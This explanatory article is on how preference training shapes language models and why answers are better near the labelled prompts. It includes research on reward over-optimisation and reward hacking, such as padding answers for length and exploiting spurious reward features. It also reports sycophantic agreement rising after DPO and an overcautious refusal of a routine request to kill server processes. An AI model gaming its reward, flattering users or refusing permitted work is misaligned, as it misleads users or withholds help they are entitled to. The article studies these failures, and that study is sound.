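# Why language models answer familiar questions more reliably than unusual ones: the reach of preference training

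## How preference training works and which questions it uses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini trained their models further to answer questions, whereas an untuned model would just continue the text. Much of this further training uses preference labels. A prompt is the text a user types in, and a preference label is a judgement, by a person or another model, that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect these labels on a limited set of prompts, then release the model to people who may ask it anything.

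Language models tend to give better answers to questions that resemble the prompts with preference labels, though there are many exceptions. A model might do badly because a question is unusual, because it is hard, or because it belongs to a kind that has no preference labels, and people often confuse these reasons. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the training works and what the labelled prompts contain.

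### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush and then rambled through Jeb Bush, John McCain, a deadline in a gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

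The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers gather prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. This is the same method as in pretraining, applied to different data. SFT teaches the model the question-and-answer format. But someone has to produce a good answer to every prompt, and the model isn't shown any answers to avoid.

In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt and a labeller picks the best one. Lambert notes in the chapter *Preference Data* that picking an answer is far easier than writing one, for both people and AI judges. The chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the alternatives, so a pair of wrong answers can still be useful for training if one is less wrong.

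Developers then use the labels in one of two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model to score answers and tunes the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Many current recipes add a last stage with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a software test replaces the judge.

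### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two answers is not yet a number that a training algorithm can push upwards. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that originally served for players in competitive games:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, and *r* is the score of an answer. If the scores are equal, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either answer. If they differ by 1, the labeller has a 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%, chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. If they differ by 2, the chance is 88%.

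A reward model is usually the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that the formula assigns high probability to the labellers' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. For example, the penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point below.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This means a recipe and a piece of tax advice that both score 3 aren't necessarily equally good. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) also worry, in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, that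 labellers compare only a limited number of prompt–answer pairs, and each of those with few others. The reward model has to extrapolate to score everything else, and it extrapolates less far for familiar questions.

### What RLHF and DPO optimise

In RLHF the language model under training goes by the name of the policy, written π. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

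In each step of training, the policy answers a prompt drawn from a collection *D*, and the reward model scores the answer. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average score minus a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref, the SFT model from which the policy started. The penalty is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the penalty's weight.

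Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The exact solution of the objective shows how strong the effect is:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, tuning with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The increase is the same even if the scores are wrong.

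The formula averages only over the prompts in the collection *D*, so no term rewards good answers to questions outside *D*. Those answers can improve only if what the model learns from the prompts in *D* carries over to them. The prompts in *D* don't need their own labels, because the reward model scores the answers.

DPO comes from turning the solution around. If the tuned policy is the starting model reweighted by the score, then the two models together determine the score: it equals β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only score differences on one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

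$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is *y_w*, the rejected one is *y_l*, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), the same curve as in Bradley–Terry. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the implied preference is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implied preference rises only to about 53%, so the loss still produces further updates. These updates are weighted most heavily toward pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

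Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so its training prompts are the same as its labelled prompts. Much of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two answers in each pair. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data, describes a test of this on a development model with 7 billion parameters. More SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs that set such answers against worse ones raised it to 72.9.

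### InstructGPT's prompts

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its data. People seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions followed by several worked examples, and some were based on uses that applicants on OpenAI's waiting list had described.

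Most later prompts came from customers who tried early InstructGPT versions in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models. The team removed prompts with a long shared opening, kept at most 200 from any one user, and left out all traffic from customers' finished products. This yielded about 13,000 training prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage, the last without any human labels. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts in the reward-model set by use:

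| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails and other writing) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information from a text | 1.9% |

Writing and brainstorming together make up 57% of the prompts. Extraction accounts for at most about 630 prompts. More than 96% of the whole dataset is in English.

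About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, labelled the answers. They were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they had passed a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Only one person labelled most comparisons. Where the team checked, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The match with the Bradley–Terry figure above is a coincidence.) The team told labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear and, generally, those that needed expertise they lacked. A question on an obscure point of engineering could therefore be collected but never labelled.

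### An open recipe from 2025

By 2025 the mix looked very different, at least where anyone can see it. The chat model of the Olmo 3 family, Olmo 3 Instruct, used 259,922 prompts at the DPO stage. Added up by category, the report's list of sources comes to this:

| Category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instruction following | 72,465 | 27.9% |
| Coding | 41,647 | 16.0% |
| Science | 35,008 | 13.5% |
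| Mathematics | 27,089 | 10.4% |
| Safety | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Two older general-purpose collections | 23,181 | 8.9% |
| Tables and assorted language tasks | 17,338 | 6.7% |
| Conversations of several turns | 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Multilingual | 6,523 | 2.5% |

Code now makes up about a sixth of the data, compared with a tiny minority of InstructGPT's. Languages other than English remain scarce. The one dedicated multilingual source supplies 2.5% of the data, though some other sources may add a little more.

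This stage no longer uses human labellers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a later analysis of the same pipeline, a size rule produced 125,000 of the pairs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000. Under the size rule, a large model (Qwen3 32B) and a tiny one from the same family (Qwen3 0.6B) each answer the prompt, and the large model's answer is marked as better without anyone reading either. The DPO loss treats such a pair exactly as it treats a person's choice. The idea for the rule comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that preference tuning can work even with mediocre chosen answers, provided the rejected ones are clearly worse.

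The labelling method also affects behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went along with users at the expense of accuracy (sycophantic agreement) more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training on the size-rule pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

No breakdown as full as these two seems to be public for the leading laboratories' commercial models. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Contracts with data vendors often forbid publication by default. Anyone judging how familiar a question is to a commercial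 model has to reason from the open recipes, which may differ considerably from the closed ones.

### How prompts get in, and what stays thin

Lambert writes that the prompts chosen for post-training (all training after pretraining) determine the range of topics a model trains on. Developers find prompts in several ways, each of which misses some topics.

User logs contain real requests, but they over-represent whoever was using the product at the time. OpenAI's early waiting list began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the customer base towards their networks. Some subjects also recur far too often in logs. When the Olmo 3 team assembled chat prompts for a later training stage, a single fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in 57,819 samples, and the team cut every such character to ten mentions. People presumably also stop asking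 for things that a chatbot once did badly, so logs contain few of those requests.

Commissioned prompts can fill a known gap, as they did early in InstructGPT's development. The writers' imagination and expertise limit what these prompts cover, as does the budget.

Generating prompts with a language model is cheaper than collecting them from people. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's earlier recipe, combined public datasets with synthetic prompts written for particular skills, and Olmo 3 reuses several of those sets. One technique gives a model a short description of a person and asks for a problem that person might pose. Another has a model extend a single prompt into a conversation by writing the follow-up requests. Both techniques can produce as many prompts as needed, but only for skills that someone thought to list.

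Filtering then deliberately removes some prompts. The Olmo 3 team removed or reduced requests for images and surplus greetings. It also removed prompts that overlapped heavily with its test questions, which is sound practice but makes those tests slightly less familiar to the model. For verifiable-reward training of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it discarded problems that the model already solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. That filter selects problems by difficulty, while the other steps determine their subjects.

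Choosing the proportions of prompts is the last step, and the Olmo 3 team did it largely by trial. It compared nine hand-made mixes with near-uniform sampling and chose by benchmark results, an approach that favours whatever the benchmarks measure. In these trials, adding more code prompts lowered the scores on code benchmarks, so counting prompts by subject is not enough to judge a mix. The team's explanation is that a prompt's subject does not guarantee a useful difference between its two answers. When the two answers are equally good, the model has almost nothing to learn from the comparison.

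### Familiar, unusual and hard

A question is in-distribution if it comes from or closely resembles a model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it is unlike that data. Both are matters of degree. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. Story-writing belongs to the largest category of training prompts, but very few of the prompts are in French, so the request resembles them closely in task and much less in language. The model wrote the story in French, though it answered some other foreign-language requests in English. Any single figure for a question's distance from the training data depends on the measure and the dataset used. French, for example, is rare among the labelled prompts but common in internet text.

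A reward model may have to judge questions that differ from its training data, which is called prompt shift, or answers that differ from it, which is called response shift. Lambert prints two answers to the question of how to sleep better, a single plain sentence from an early model and a full page with headings and numbered steps. A reward model trained only on labels for plain sentences would face response shift on the full page, even though the question is the same. It would face prompt shift if the answers kept their familiar style but the question was about, say, Norwegian salvage law. The two shifts often occur together because unusual questions lead to unusual answers.

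RLHF causes response shift on its own, because the policy's answers change during training. The KL penalty limits how far they move. Developers can also collect new labels on the current model's answers, and Lambert notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. DPO has a similar mismatch when the preference pairs come from other models, as they do in Olmo 3. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing it by first training the starting model to imitate the chosen answers. The KL penalty doesn't limit prompt shift in a comparable way, because developers compute it on the training prompts as well.

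A question's difficulty is separate from how unusual it is. "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" is strange but easy, yet InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered theories about how a sock might help the brain out of its meditative state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few prompts with false premises, which is plausible, though they did not test it. Mathematics questions, by contrast, can be hard even when they are familiar. Mathematics is among the subjects with the most data at every stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's training. The finished 7-billion-parameter model scores 87.3% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, but 32.5% on the 2025 AIME, a harder American school competition. Most of that gap is surely due to difficulty.

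A type of question can be common in training yet have no preference labels. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data includes 227,579 prompts on using software tools, 159,882 logic puzzles and 310,572 other reasoning problems with checkable answers. These make up nearly a third of the SFT prompts, but the DPO stage used no prompts from these sources. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, still rose from 18.0 to 28.4 during that stage, while its score on a test of tool use rose only from 48.9 to 49.6.

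## Why answers are better near the labelled questions

Olmo 3's scores on logic puzzles and tool use suggest that preference training can help with questions it didn't include, but not reliably. Near the labelled prompts, the reward is more likely to be correct because labels constrain it, and training adjusts the model's answers directly. Farther away, both the reward and the answers depend on what the network carries over from other questions.

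### What a label leaves open

A single preference label carries very little information. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a labeller who prefers a more cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records which answer won, but not how much the labeller cared about caution or brevity, or how they would choose between two longer answers. The reward model has to infer all that from many such comparisons, and its scores outside the labelled data are extrapolations. If the rejected answers are all obviously bad, Zhao notes, a model trained on the labels may learn crude lessons about format or refusals and nothing subtle about truthfulness.

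Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take this to its extreme in a mathematical model. Every possible answer has its own quality, which they draw independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*, and labellers compare *M* pairs of answers. Since the qualities are independent, the labels carry no information about any answer outside those pairs, and the best guess for such an answer is simply the average. The average improvement over the starting model then cannot exceed

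$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL budget, a cap on how far the policy may move from its starting model. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so when labels are scarce, further optimisation gains nothing. The number *p* reflects how well labels on some prompts carry over to others. If *pM* is close to zero, so is the possible gain.

Real answers aren't independent, and a reward model gives similar scores to similar answers, so some of what it learns carries over to new questions. To measure this, the same team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices and used them to pick answers to 128 prompts that had no labels. As the training data grew from 600 comparisons on 2 prompts to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, the best achievable gain on the 128 new prompts rose roughly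 in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. The experiment didn't vary how unusual the new prompts were, so it doesn't measure how quickly the benefit shrinks as prompts become less like the labelled ones.

### What tuning does with a score

The formula for the ideal tuned policy, which the previous section stated, follows from a short calculation. Take a single prompt and choose the probabilities π(*y*) of its possible answers so as to maximise

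$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while the probabilities add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Only the score and the logarithm vary from answer to answer. The logarithm therefore equals *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating yields

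$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this is its only maximum.

In this example with invented numbers, the reference model (the one from which tuning starts) gives a sound answer to a question 70% of the time and a flawed answer 30% of the time. With β at 0.5, a score gap of +1 in favour of the sound answer multiplies its odds by *e*², about 7.4, and raises its share to 94.5%. A gap of 0 leaves it at 70%. If the reward model wrongly favours the flawed answer, with a gap of −1, the share of sound answers falls to 24%. The table also shows results for a stronger and a weaker KL penalty.

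| Score of sound answer minus score of flawed answer | Sound answers, β = 2 | Sound answers, β = 0.5 | Sound answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 79.4% | 94.5% | 99.998% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| −1 | 58.6% | 24.0% | 0.01% |

Questions of a well-labelled kind should often fall into the top row. On an unfamiliar kind, more questions will fall into the other two rows. A wrong score lowers the share of sound answers more than a right score raises it, because the reference model was already right most of the time. If the gap is always 1 in size and β is 0.5, the reward model must score the sound answer higher on about 65% of questions just to keep the policy at its original 70%. At 60%, which is clearly better than chance, tuning would lower the share of sound answers to about 66%.

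A reward can also look fine on ordinary answers and still fail under optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three answers to one prompt. Two common answers, each with a probability of 49%, have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward ranks them correctly. A third answer has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. Someone who checked samples from the starting model would rarely find the problem. The average acceptability starts at 0.74, but as the KL penalty weakens towards zero, the policy concentrates on the third answer and the average falls to 0.4.

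### Prompts that training never visits

A single network answers all prompts, although the formula treats each prompt as if training had optimised it separately. No gap of +1 or −1 acts on the answer to a question outside the training collection, but that answer can still change because updates for other prompts alter the parameters that all prompts share.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed a clear example of this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put one of two tags, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, to imitate two characters in equal proportion. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model played each character about half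 the time and scored 40% under either tag.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers on 480 prompts, all with tag A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under tag A but fell to zero under tag B, although the questions were the same and the model plainly still had the ability to answer them. The formula, applied to each prompt separately, would have predicted an improvement under both tags, since a correct answer would earn the same reward under either.

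Their explanation is that training changed how often the model played each character but did not change the characters themselves. In the mathematical version, the policy is a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours, and training shifts weight towards the behaviours that earn the most reward on the training prompts. The weight of any behaviour that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. What a behaviour does on other prompts has no effect on its weight.

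The effect remained after several changes to the set-up, including one that replaced the tags with two different question collections. In a version with six tags, a model trained on three of them refused to answer questions with the other three.

The team built these models to fail, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this. I take the result as proof that this kind of failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often. Shared parameters often help, as they did with InstructGPT's French story.

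### Over-optimisation

Mistakes in the reward do more damage the harder developers optimise for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the source of truth and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

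They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

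$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient *a* represents the early gain from optimisation, and *b* represents the losses that accumulate later. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they could withstand more optimisation. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

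Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain why true quality falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Picking higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, but only by half as much as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy drifting towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the two scores diverge. They inferred this from the curves and did not test it separately.

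This experiment tested response shift, since the prompts came from the same broad collection throughout. I think the decline is likely to start earlier on unfamiliar prompts, because the reward model has less relevant training data for them from the start, but this is an extrapolation from the experiment's result.

In 2022, the team also found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data didn't help at all. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't raise the gold score for a given amount of movement. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

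They also estimated that, under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each round, adds *b·d*·log *k* to the final gold score. This is one reason to collect labels in many batches.

Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the pattern across tuning methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear before a model has finished its first pass through the training data.

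The 2022 team found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues now propose that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(*pM*). A smaller budget wastes some of the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Much of this evidence comes from experiments that use a model in place of human labellers. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment with human labels that supports the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and tuned a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

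### Cues that stand in for quality

Reward models often misjudge answers by relying on a feature that usually accompanies good ones. Length is the standard example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so labellers choose longer answers more often, and a reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself. The policy can then earn more reward by padding its answers.

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert prints two answers from Tülu 3 models to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT model wrote four plain paragraphs. The DPO model covered similar material with numbered points, bold labels and separate sections on applications and challenges, even though its developers had trained it with a version of DPO that controls for length.

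For that question the longer answer may well be better, and Lambert notes that people often like long, complete answers. Length doesn't always indicate quality, though. A page of headings suits a request for sleep advice, but not a question whose whole answer is a date. If few of the labelled prompts called for short answers, the reward model would have few examples from which to learn the difference.

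Words can also act as cues. In 2023 someone asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on a server, a routine way to stop programs. The model apologised and said it should not give recommendations about harming processes. Requests containing "kill" are more likely than most to call for a refusal, but not when they come from a system administrator. Lambert, who reports the case, says such refusals have become less common and cautions that system prompts and the developers' data guidelines contribute to them along with the tuning method. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

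The labels determine which cue dominates. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tuned summarisation models against different rewards. Rewarding general quality made the summaries too wordy. Rewarding factual consistency made them too short, presumably because a short summary has fewer places to be wrong.

Smaller models seem to rely more on simple cues. In the 2024 work on DPO-type methods, they extrapolated more strongly on length than larger models did. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't fix over-optimisation in those experiments, and may have made it worse.

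### Many models fit the same labels

Many different reward models may do equally well on the same held-out labels. Statisticians call a training process underspecified when it reliably produces good results on familiar data but variable results elsewhere. To test for this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, making 25 per size.

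The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out labels. For the middle size, with 770 million parameters, accuracy on a dataset of helpful dialogue averaged 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But given 16 new answers to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time, on both the dialogue task and a summarisation task, at every size. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement because the policy moved towards answers that its particular reward model scored highly.

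Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed with one another more than those that didn't. So where the labels don't determine which answer is better, the outcome depends partly on accidents of pretraining that the developers probably can't see.

Combining several reward models helps because one may correct another's error. The team got better results from ensembles of five than from single reward models, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. But the ensembles still failed when all five made the same mistake, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly. Reward models trained on the same labels are quite likely to make the same mistakes where those labels have gaps.

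Policies are underspecified in the same way. In the Alice and Bob experiment, a third character who answered correctly under both tags would have received the same reward as Alice on the training prompts, so training under tag A alone would not have favoured this more useful character. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when behaviours in their mathematical model tie for the highest reward, those that start with more weight grow relative to the rest. The model's behaviour under tag B would therefore depend on its tendencies before tuning.

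### Theoretical guarantees

Can anyone prove that RLHF carries over to new prompts? Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, do so under strong conditions. They compare the policy that training finds using *n* prompts with the best possible policy, averaging over all prompts from the same source. With high probability, the gap between the two is at most of order

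$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the bound.

The proof rests on stability. If swapping one training prompt for another barely changes how the policy performs on any prompt, then its performance on the training set is a fair guide to its performance on new prompts. To establish stability, Li and colleagues describe each prompt–answer pair by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(*x*, *a*), where *a* is the answer. They then form a matrix that records the directions in which the features of possible answers vary, averaged over the training prompts:

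$$V_S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\phi(x_i,a)\big]$$

The feature-coverage condition requires the feature vector for every possible prompt and answer to lie almost entirely within those directions. The part outside them can be no longer than ε_n, which must shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*.

Suppose there are only two features, caution and legal accuracy. If the answers to the training prompts differ in caution but not in legal accuracy, the matrix has no direction for legal accuracy. An answer about salvage law then has a large leftover part, and the condition fails. If the answers vary only slightly in some direction, the 1/√*n* rate still holds, but its constant becomes very large.

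The condition has to hold for all prompts, which is close to assuming that no question is unfamiliar in any way that matters. The theorem helps explain why a model can do well on new questions that combine familiar features, but it doesn't guarantee good answers to questions with a feature that the training prompts lacked.

The linear-reward assumption is also restrictive because it makes the true reward a weighted sum of fixed features, with the same weights for every question. If longer answers are better for advice but worse for arithmetic, a single weight on length can't represent the difference. The reward would need separate features for length in advice and length in arithmetic, and the training prompts would have to cover both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may be more complicated than a linear reward allows, and warn that relying on the guarantee in safety-critical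 settings could lead people to underestimate errors.

The analysis also assumes that the true rewards on the training prompts are known, so it leaves out the reward model's mistakes. For the usual kind of training, which updates on one randomly chosen prompt at a time, matching the 1/√*n* rate takes about *n*⁴ steps, or roughly 10¹⁸ for the 31,000 prompts of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage. The team's own experiments were simulations in 24 and 32 dimensions.

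Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the linear assumption and allow the reward model to be wrong. One part of their result limits how far the policy's average learned reward can differ from its true reward:

$$\text{difference}\;\le\;C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{policy}}\times(\text{typical reward error on the labelled distribution})$$

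The typical error is a root-mean-square average. The two factors separate prompt shift from response shift. *C*_policy grows as the policy's answers move away from those that the labellers judged. The prompt factor is

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_x\frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}$$

where ρ(*x*) is a prompt's share of actual use and ρ_label(*x*) its share of the labelled prompts. If the shares match everywhere, the factor is 1.

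For example, suppose all prompts are in French or English, 20% of actual use is in French, and the mix of questions within each language is the same in actual use as in the labelled prompts. The factor is about 2.2 if 1% of the labelled prompts are French, and about 6.4 if 0.1% are. If none are, the factor is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

These bounds are worst-case limits, so even when the bound is infinite, a model may answer well in French from what it learned in pretraining. Calculating the factor for a real system would require knowing how common each kind of question is, both in use and among the labelled questions.

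## Measuring how far a question lies from the training prompts

Researchers don't have full counts of what people ask, so they compare a sample of training prompts with a sample of prompts from later use. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used four measures to estimate how much such samples differ, then tested whether models did worse on prompts unlike those in their training data. Their study, LENS, found large drops in performance, but distance from the training prompts explains these drops less well than it first appears to.

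### Four ways to compare collections of prompts

Two of the measures, MAUVE and the Δ-score, use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and similar texts usually get similar lists.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed their measure to compare machine-written text with human text. It sorts the embeddings of both collections into clusters and counts what share of each collection falls in each cluster. Let *P* stand for the shares of the training prompts and *Q* for those of the new prompts. The KL divergence between them is infinite if one collection has a cluster that the other lacks, so MAUVE compares each with a mixture of the two:

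$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\qquad \text{point}_\lambda=\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The constant *c* sets the scale. The score is 1 for identical collections and close to 0 for collections with almost no overlap.

This area reflects two kinds of mismatch. New prompts may be of kinds that were rare in training, or the training prompts may include kinds that are missing from the new ones. Only the first should worry someone asking a question. Suppose the training prompts are spread evenly over ten clusters and all the new prompts fall in one of them. Every new prompt is of a familiar kind, but with *c* at 5 the MAUVE score is only about 0.02.

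MAUVE also ignores differences within a cluster. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) found that deleting every "a", "an" and "the" from a set of web texts barely changed cluster-based scores, while swapping the first halves of texts with one another had a clear effect. Clusters fitted to general web text were poor at separating texts by topic, so a shift from tenancy law to salvage law might barely change the score. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) found that the choice of embedding matters too.

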